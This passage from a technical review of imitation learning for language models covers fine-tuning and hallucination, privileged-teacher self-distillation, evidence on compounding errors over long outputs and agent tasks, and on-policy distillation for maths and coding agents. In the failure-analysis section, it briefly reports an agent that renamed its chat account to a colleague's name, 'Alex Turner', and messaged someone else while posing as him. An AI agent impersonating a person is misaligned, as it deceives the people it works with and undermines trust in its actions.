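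Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model asked who wrote a research paper may be unsure and happen to write "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author generally knew who it was, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell is the author and goes on to write about Maxwell's paper. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates the effect, and found that the effect shrank in simple games.

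### Demonstrations by people who know more than the model

The person who writes an example answer for fine-tuning often knows facts that the model does not. In a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman argued that such examples teach a model to make things up. If the model doesn't know who wrote a book, an answer that names the author mainly teaches it to respond to such questions with a name. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the answers. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact, more often. His example was Alpaca, an early model trained on another model's answers.

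Schulman thought that behaviour cloning on examples that admit uncertainty could teach a model to write "I don't know" but not when to write it. The right time depends on what that particular model knows, which the person writing the examples can't see, so here the expert lacks information rather than the learner. He proposed reinforcement learning, which can reward or penalise the model's own answers.

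Two early studies supported parts of his argument. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but not its factual accuracy. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers its training examples gave to unfamiliar questions. If those answers were "I don't know", the model tended to give that answer too. A developer can therefore get around Schulman's objection by first testing what the model knows and then writing the examples accordingly.

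Later work confirms that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does harm but explains the harm differently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites several studies, including Kang's, in which models had trouble learning new facts through fine-tuning. One of these studies, by Gekhman and colleagues, found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly and that learning them can make models forget facts they already knew.

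Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, examined this effect with simple factual questions, such as the capital of a country. They repeatedly tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to find questions it always or never answered correctly. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other questions it had always answered correctly. Accuracy reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model already knew, accuracy ended at 96%.

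The team then compared possible causes by training the model on invented facts. Facts about cities with plausible invented names, such as "Bergadena", led it to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. Schulman had argued that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. If that were the only cause, both kinds of fact should have done about the same damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

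This is good evidence about forgetting, but it only partly answers Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Schulman's argument also covers questions the model could never answer, where the harm is that it guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, and a model can have both problems.

Two remedies reduced the forgetting. The first penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The second updates only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. This kept accuracy at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. On Alpaca's instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak,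 compared with 1.7 points for the first remedy and 0.9 for the second.

The kind of fact matters as well as the number. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when all the training data about one type of knowledge is new to the model, even a small amount of it can markedly increase hallucination. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) therefore limits the facts in example answers to those the model already knows. Fine-tuning can then teach the model how to answer without training it to assert things it has no basis for.

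### Experts that see more than the learner

Roboticists often deliberately give the expert extra information. In *Learning by Cheating*, a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues that shares its title with Bagnell's lecture, a program learned to drive in simulation with access to the exact layout of the scene. A second program, which had only a camera, then learned to imitate it. The first program didn't have to learn to see and drive at the same time. It could also label any situation the second one reached with the action it would take, a task that is tiring and sometimes dangerous for a person. Bagnell treats the planner that taught DAgger to play *Super Mario Bros.* as the original case, and describes the same approach for drones and walking robots. An informed teacher trained in simulation corrects a student that has only realistic sensors, and the student is then put on the real machine.

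*Privileged information* is information the expert has when acting but the learner will not have when deployed. Robert and Qader conclude from the robotics research that such information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from what it perceives. A camera image shows where the other cars are, so the second driver could recover most of what the first one knew. In RMA, a robotics method, the learner is trained to estimate the hidden information from its own recent history. If the learner cannot recover the information, an *imitation gap* remains, however good the training is.

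A short derivation shows what the student learns in that case. Let z be everything the learner sees, r the hidden information and a an action. The expert's policy is q(a | z, r) and the learner's is p(a | z). Given z, each possible value of r has probability P(r | z), but the learner has to use the same p for all of them. Its expected log loss is

− Σ_r P(r | z) Σ_a q(a | z, r) log p(a | z)

Since p does not depend on r, we can do the sum over r first:

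− Σ_a q̄(a | z) log p(a | z), where q̄(a | z) = Σ_r P(r | z) q(a | z, r)

This is the log loss for copying a single expert with the policy q̄, and it is lowest when p equals q̄. The learner's policy is therefore an average of what the expert would do for each possible r, weighted by how likely each r is. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the same result for language models. It also shows that the remaining gap between learner and expert equals the mutual information between a and r given z, which measures how much the expert's action reveals about the hidden information.

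Suppose a coding agent has to enter a port number that is written in a settings file. The number is 8080 in 80% of projects and 3000 in the rest. The expert has already read the file and always enters the right number. The best copy enters 8080 80% of the time and 3000 20% of the time, so it is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Always entering 8080 would be right 80% of the time. The copy's remaining loss at this step is 0.5. The agent could avoid this loss by opening the file, but the best copy never opens it because no demonstration does.

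### When the expert is the same model with the answer

In 2026 Zhao and colleagues introduced *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), in which the learner serves as its own privileged expert. It works like ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also receives a worked solution to each maths problem. The method needs no larger model because the teacher's advantage comes from having the solution.

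The teacher sees the solution, but the student can recover it only by solving the problem. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, shows a model trained with such a teacher that later appeals to a "reference solution", although its prompt contains none. Robert and Qader describe a less visible effect. A teacher that knows the answer has little uncertainty, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to skip the doubts and second attempts that it still needs. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, training with privileged information lowered scores by up to 17% for models that reason at length.

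In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues measured how much the teacher depends on the worked solution. They cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the model continue with or without the solution. The table shows how often the model reached the correct answer.

| Model | Original attempt | With the solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Failed | 77% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | Failed | 67% | 50% |
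| Qwen3-1.7B | Succeeded | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | Succeeded | 99% | 97% |

When given the solution to an unrelated problem, the smaller model recovered from only 32% of the failed attempts, so the advantage came from the solution's content. Yet about 72% of the attempts used to train this model never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. The teacher therefore gave most of its advice on attempts where it relied heavily on information the student lacked.

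Hossain and colleagues propose OASIS, which trains only on attempts that end in a correct answer. It improved the models by 3.2 to 3.8 points on average across three sets of competition problems. Ordinary OPSD improved the 1.7B model by 3.05 points but an 8B model by only 0.14. The imitation gap may not explain all of this difference, because an attempt that hits the length limit also contains no example of how to finish. From the 1.7B to the 4B model, the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell by more than half, but OPSD's benefit also fell. If the gap were the only thing limiting OPSD, a smaller gap should have increased its benefit.

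Other studies cast doubt on whether the student learns much from the hidden solution. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that had various versions of the solution with a teacher that had none. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points without any solution, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The difference between the polished solution and none was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They attribute much of the gain to the teacher being in a mode that reasons at length while the student answered directly. When the student's training attempts were also long, scores fell instead of rising.

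In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues reported in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% when they trained it to match the informed teacher exactly. Its answers also became much shorter. OPSD normally caps how much any one token can contribute to the loss. He and colleagues showed that this cap can push the student *away* from the teacher, and that scores then rise. They used a far tighter cap than the other two studies, so this effect may not fully explain those studies' results.

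They then trained students to move away from the teacher. The 8B model's score rose by 47 points to 73.8%, and its answers became almost four times as long. Giving the teacher solutions to unrelated problems worked nearly as well, at 71.5%. The competition has only 30 problems, and all three models tested belong to the same family, but the gains are too large to be explained by a few lucky answers. They suggest that copying an informed expert can teach a model to stop reasoning too soon, and that training it to move away from the expert can undo this.

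Developers can also limit the extra information they give the teacher. Robert and Qader report that Yu and colleagues distilled a strong model into a weaker one and tested the weaker model, the student, on C-Eval, a set of exam questions. The student scored 63.0 with a teacher that had no extra information, 59.5 with one that had the final answer, and 71.3 with one that had hints about the steps without the calculations. In Zhang's experiments, a method that relied mainly on a teacher shown the first half of the solution beat the standard method by 2.3 points and reduced unsupported shortcuts by 21.7%. Both results fit the rule from robotics, because a student is more likely to work out the next step for itself than the final answer.

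## Whether errors grow with length in generated text

If errors compound as they did for ALVINN's van, a language model's error rate should climb as it writes. Length by itself should do much less harm if copying demonstrations is usually enough for text. Researchers have tested this since 2019, but have used "compounding" to mean several different quantities.

### What the claim is

One can measure the probability that a response of n tokens contains no error, the average number of errors in such a response, or the error rate at token n given the errors so far. Only the last measure shows whether mistakes cause more mistakes.

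*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple formula for this. Let q_t be the error rate at step t, q̄ the rate when everything so far is correct, and c the amount that each earlier error adds. Then

q_t ≈ q̄ + c(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_{t−1}) = q̄(1 + c)^(t−1)

Suppose two models each write 400 tokens and start with an error rate of 0.1% per token. In the first model, errors don't affect the later error rate. In the second, each error raises it by one percentage point from then on. The first model makes 0.4 errors per response on average, and the second makes about 5. Yet both have the same 67% chance of writing a response without any errors, because they behave identically until the first error. Counting error-free responses therefore can't show whether errors compound.

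The disputed claim is that c is above zero in real models and large enough to matter. The T²ε bound covers the worst case, in which one error spoils every later step. A rising error rate doesn't prove the claim, because later steps may be harder, or a long context may reduce accuracy even if everything in it is correct.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known argument that long outputs must fail is about the chance of a perfect response. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

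P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. What needs testing is whether the errors of real systems are independent and impossible to repair. The slide itself included the words "assuming independence of errors", and LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

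Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its prompts and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but half of its 500-token responses are perfect. If every token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 0.7% of those responses would be perfect.

The possibility of repair changes the result even more. Suppose that a response on the right track leaves it with probability e at each token, and that a response off the track returns with probability r. In the long run, it is off the track for a fraction of the time equal to

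e / (e + r)

In LeCun's argument, the chance of recovering at each token, r, is zero, so every response eventually goes off track and stays there. In Kääriäinen's lamp example, r equals the error rate, e, because only another error can correct the record, and the long-run fraction of tokens that are off track is 50%. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that fraction is 9%, and a 500-token response ends on track 91% of the time.

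The formula is true of any model if e counts only the tokens after which no correct answer is possible, and if e can vary from token to token. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines an error in a similar way, as the model committing to a meaning from which it can't get back to the right answer. Under this definition, a wrong step that the model later corrects doesn't count, so 1% may be far too high a value for e. The formula therefore predicts nothing until someone measures e over long answers.

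Text can be correct even if no person would have written it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made this point about the claim that models drift away from their training data. As a passage gets longer, the probability that a model would produce those exact words and the probability that a person would write them diverge almost automatically, even if every sentence is true.

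### Early measurements on small models

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own mistakes make its later text worse, it should write better when it continues a person's text than when it continues its own. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles. Each trial began with 20 words of a real article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the same article or the model. The model then wrote another 20 words.

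The model's continuations scored at most about 1% better on automatic measures when they followed human text instead of the model's own, and this gain did not clearly grow with the length of the preceding text. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the continuations 3.61 on average after 60 words of human text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's text. Ratings of how well the continuations fit the preceding text differed by about 3% between the two cases, and this difference did not clearly grow with length either.

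The team also shuffled the words of the human text into nonsense. This did more damage, lowering scores by 6 to 10% compared with those after the original text. But the damage shrank when the model wrote for a while before the team measured its output. He and colleagues called this *self-recovery* and suggested it might prevent errors from accumulating.

They acknowledged that a model that ignores all preceding text would pass their test. The raters judged whether the text was grammatical, informative and logical, so a fluent but false biography could score well. The longest passages they tried were only about 100 words.

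Arora and colleagues used longer texts and a stricter measure. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 passages up to a total of 512 tokens each, and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as the expert. At each token, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the expert's, then added up these errors along the model's own text. Without compounding, the total would equal the number of tokens times the average error on human text. The actual total exceeded this by a percentage that grew almost in proportion to length, so total error grew almost with the square of the length.

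The extra error was still modest, at 39% when the model sampled tokens from its probabilities and 61% when it always chose the most probable token, which often made it repeat the same sentence. In the theoretical worst case, compounding would multiply the total error over several hundred tokens by several hundred. The expert had also learned only from human text, so its probabilities after a garbled passage may not be a reliable standard for measuring error.

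The study's most useful finding is that *perplexity*, a standard measure of language models, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the model's average error on human text, but only 0.40 with its average error on its own text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss on human text, and lower is better. A perplexity test never puts the model's own tokens into the context, so it can't measure what happens after a mistake. A network's perplexity is also the same whichever method is used to choose its tokens, while the extra error ranged from 25% to 70% depending on the method. Roboticists had the same problem with cloned drivers that predicted held-out recordings well but drove badly.

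The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues examined only the 20 words after a short passage and mostly sampled tokens at random. Arora and colleagues followed hundreds of tokens and found much of the extra error when the model always chose the most likely token. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models were tiny by current standards and not trained to reason through problems.

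### When the context is full of wrong answers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models on a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word and has to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so they could measure the error rate at each turn separately from the chance of a perfect run.

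All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the team rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. In the formula above, this means c is greater than zero.

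Larger models handled long contexts better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so larger size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before answering, often called thinking models, were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation. The other is that the software removed earlier reasoning from the context, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy, and asking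 models to check their earlier work gave mixed results. Deleting older turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on them.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. If every answer so far is wrong, the next one is likely to be wrong too, and a model that is better at predicting text will be better at predicting that. This would explain why larger models were also affected. It resembles the self-delusion described by Ortega and colleagues, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence about the expert. The experiment doesn't show whether the model is following the pattern of errors too closely, as this explanation implies, or failing because the text is unlike anything in its training.

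Similar effects appear in less artificial tasks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) breaks long answers into parts that a program can check. Models were more accurate near the beginning of an answer than later in it. Experiments that edited the earlier text showed that later errors depend strongly on whether the answer so far is correct.

### Which part of a long task goes wrong

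An overall error rate can hide very different kinds of failure. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separated three of them by having Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model had to recognise whether it had already seen a record's code, process the record by adding two numbers and copying the code in capitals, and increase a counter by one. Its own answers stayed in the context.

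| | Errors over 400 steps, in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Recognising repeated codes | 0.2% per step before step 200, 1.1% after |
| Processing the current record | Between 0.4% and 0.5% per step throughout |
| Counter | None in 8,000 steps |

Much of the rise in recognition errors has a cause other than compounding. Codes that repeated after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in the run, and these were the hardest to recognise. For codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. It also mistook new codes for old ones once before step 200 and 39 times after it, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although this check included only five late errors.

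The counter failed in a different way. When Serval secretly added 10 to it once, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. As in the record of the lamp, each entry depends on the last. In a repeat of the test, each new message also included the last correct count, and all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. Over 200 steps, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. With the correct count repeated before each message, the counter never went wrong. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, restoring the counter for at least five steps in only 8 of the 15 runs where Serval could judge the result. The counter later failed again in 4 of those 8.

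The chance of repair, r, therefore depends heavily on what information the model receives. In this experiment, a program that knew the right answer supplied the reminder, but an agent would need to get it from a trustworthy source such as a file or a database. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Tasks that take a person a day

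If one early slip usually ruined everything after it, agents could not finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The uncertainty range is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged in a May 2026 report that AI companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more.

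LeCun's formula can accommodate this, but only with a very small e. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which success falls to 50%:

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

With e at 1%, H is 69 steps, and each time e halves, H doubles. Suppose a day-long task takes an agent 100,000 tokens. For the agent to succeed half the time, its chance of a fatal error per token must be no more than about 7 in a million. At 1%, its chance of success would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. Success on such tasks therefore rules out the numbers in LeCun's example. It doesn't tell us how often agents make mistakes, because they can recover from some of them. An agent that mistypes a command, for example, can read the error message and try again.

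METR's results also provide a rough test of whether the fatal-error rate is constant. If it were constant over the time a person would need, success would halve with every additional 12 hours, and a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of

12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 3.9 hours

METR's estimate of the 80% horizon, as Metavert reports it, was only about 1.5 hours. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with 80% success at 1.5 hours would have 17% success at 12 hours, rather than the estimated 50%. Across the models Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas a constant rate implies a factor of 3.1. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the exponential formula predicts. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model may fail some short ones because it lacks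 a skill and complete some very long ones. Models may also repair some of their errors, which would contribute to the slower decline.

However, human time is only a rough substitute for the number of steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

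Benchmarks also overstate how well models do ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) used company data to compare METR-based estimates with the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as those tasks. METR's update that month added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the new tasks was to design tests of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models seem to have failed because of poor judgement rather than accumulated small errors.

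*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests the exponential formula more directly, using 23,392 runs by agents based on ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks. With a constant error rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%, which suggests that its errors made further errors more likely. The average over all ten models fell more slowly than the formula predicts, from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, while ten identical models with a constant error rate would have fallen to 34%. The average was no lower on very long tasks, at 52%. The stronger models account for much of this, since three of them still succeeded on at least 79% of the very long tasks.

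### What is still undecided

For single responses, the main gap in the evidence is how models handle mistakes within their own reasoning. Sinha and colleagues showed that thinking models can ignore wrong answers from earlier turns, but the software had deleted the reasoning behind those answers. When a model reasons for thousands of tokens before one answer, its earlier steps stay in the context. In the same study, GPT-5 could still add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one fatal error in 10,000 steps if the rate were constant. But the team did not plant errors inside the reasoning to see whether the model would repair them or build on them.

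It is unclear how much of agents' failure on long tasks comes from errors that cause more errors and how much from a single mistake that nobody corrects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

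They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It changed the name on its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent made a few bad decisions early on and never checked them, but its error rate did not rise over those turns.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures can't show how often agents make similar mistakes and recover. To find out, researchers would need to plant the same error at different points in otherwise successful runs and compare how often current agents notice it, with and without evidence that something is wrong.

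## Whether correcting a language model on its own outputs works better than demonstrations

If a model's mistakes lead to further mistakes, correcting its own attempts should help it more than showing it new demonstrations. In tests by several teams since 2025, corrections did better on long software tasks and took much less computation to raise mathematics scores, but a controlled study of short answers found no consistent difference. The expert giving the corrections is itself a language model, and its advice gets worse as the learner's text moves away from anything the expert would write. DAgger didn't have this problem when its expert was a planning program teaching Mario to jump.

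### Scoring the learner token by token

The usual way to correct a language model on its own text is on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version:

1. The learner writes a response, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The expert reads the response and gives its own probability for each of those tokens. This takes a single pass through the expert, which doesn't have to write anything.
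3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the expert's probability minus the logarithm of the learner's.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The learner then writes new responses.

Averaged over all the tokens the learner might choose at some point in the text, the score equals minus the reverse KL divergence, KL(learner ‖ expert). The update therefore reduces this divergence. Suppose the learner has written "7 × 8 =" in the middle of a solution and might continue in two ways:

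| Next token | Learner's probability | Expert's probability | Score if the learner writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.60 | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| 54 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |

If the learner writes 54, the update sharply lowers the probability of 54 at this point, and if it writes 56, the update slightly raises the probability of 56. The reverse KL here is 0.6 × (−0.50) + 0.4 × 3.69 = 1.18.

The expert scores each token given everything before it. If the learner writes 54 and then adds 6, the expert also gives 60 a high probability, so the wrong total is barely penalised and the penalty falls on the token that caused the error. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the learner answered by doing the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The expert penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final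 answer. Reinforcement learning usually gives the whole response a single score, which doesn't show where the mistake was.

With DAgger, the expert would write its own next token after "7 × 8 =", almost always 56, and the learner would train on that token regardless of what it had written. In on-policy distillation, the learner gets a positive score for 56 only when it writes 56 itself. If it gave 56 a one-in-a-thousand chance, that would take about a thousand attempts. Some developers instead compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token, but this only partly solves the problem. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar show that reverse KL does little to raise the learner's probability for a token it has nearly ruled out, even if the expert strongly prefers that token.

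### Results in mathematics

The best-known evidence for the method comes from the team behind the Qwen3 models. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on an expert's responses, then continued in one of two ways. Thinking Machines reprints their results on AIME 2024 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
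| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Demonstrations, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time, although someone had to train the expert first. The table doesn't show what another 1,800 hours of training on demonstrations would have achieved.

To test this, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 demonstrations, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. From the trend in their fine-tuning results, the researchers estimated that reaching 70% with demonstrations alone would take about 2 million prompts. That would require 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the demonstrations already existed, and about 30 times as much if the expert had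 to write them.

Nobody ran the version with 2 million prompts, so the compute saving is an estimate. Thinking Machines also cites an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on demonstrations. It scores 86% on the same competition, though DeepSeek didn't say how many demonstrations it used. Demonstrations can therefore take a model of this size well past 70%, and the advantage of on-policy distillation here is that it needs less compute.

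The method is now common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use it, and *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds Kimi K3. Many of these developers use it to merge several expert models into one learner of the same size. They further train copies of one model, each in a single field such as mathematics or coding, and then have each copy score the learner's responses in its field.

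*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this step entirely replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, although DeepSeek still used reinforcement learning to train the specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialists, with no reward for correct answers. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as the expert to recover skills it had lost in later training. Many developers clearly find the method practical, but its popularity doesn't show how well demonstrations from the same specialists would have worked.

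### A controlled test on short answers

On-policy distillation usually differs from fine-tuning on demonstrations in two ways. The learner trains on its own text, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence instead of the forward one, KL(expert ‖ learner). Piskorz and colleagues varied these separately. On medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, they trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to copy experts with 7 to 8 billion. In all their main experiments, the learner received the expert's probabilities for every possible next token, which is more information than an ordinary demonstration contains.

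For the Llama models, the best average accuracy was 72% with the learner's own text and 73% with the expert's. The direction of the divergence mattered more than who wrote the text. With forward KL, accuracy was between 71% and 73% with either source. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

The learner's own text did help on harder versions of a task. The team trained models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, then tested them on a harder version with four numbers. Models trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher. But after further reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had trained on the expert's text.

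The expert's answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to build up. Piskorz and colleagues repeated the experiment on mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, and on-policy distillation with reverse KL scored highest at the lower learning rate. They treat this result as only suggestive because they ran each setting once. For short answers, though, their results give developers little reason to generate new responses throughout training.

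### When the learner starts and the expert finishes

Coding agents are a better test because a single task can take dozens of turns. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs and requests from open-source projects. An agent has to explore the code, find the problem and submit a change that passes the project's tests.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far learners drift from their expert on tasks of this kind. The learners had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and had already trained on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team collected 50 runs from each model on 10 tasks. At every turn, they used another model to convert each run's history so far into a vector of 4,096 numbers, then measured the distance between the learner's set of vectors and the expert's.

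This distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close together throughout, so behaviour cloning had not prevented covariate shift. But the measurement doesn't show that the learner's error rate was rising. Two good programmers who opened different files would also drift apart by this measure, because the history keeps every earlier difference.

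The team's remedy is to have the expert take over partway through a run:

1. The learner works on a bug for a random number of turns, up to 30.
2. The expert takes over and finishes the task. The software rewrites the history in the expert's format but doesn't mention that another model began the run.
3. The project's tests check the result, and the team discards runs that fail.
4. A simple filter discards runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.
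5. The learner trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns stay in the context, but it doesn't learn to repeat them.

In one such run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it, giving the learner an example of recovering from a bad start. Unlike DAgger's expert, this one takes control, so the tests can check the finished work. But the expert's actions then produce the later states, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

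The 32-billion-parameter learner solved the following shares of SWE-bench Verified:

| Fine-tuning data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |

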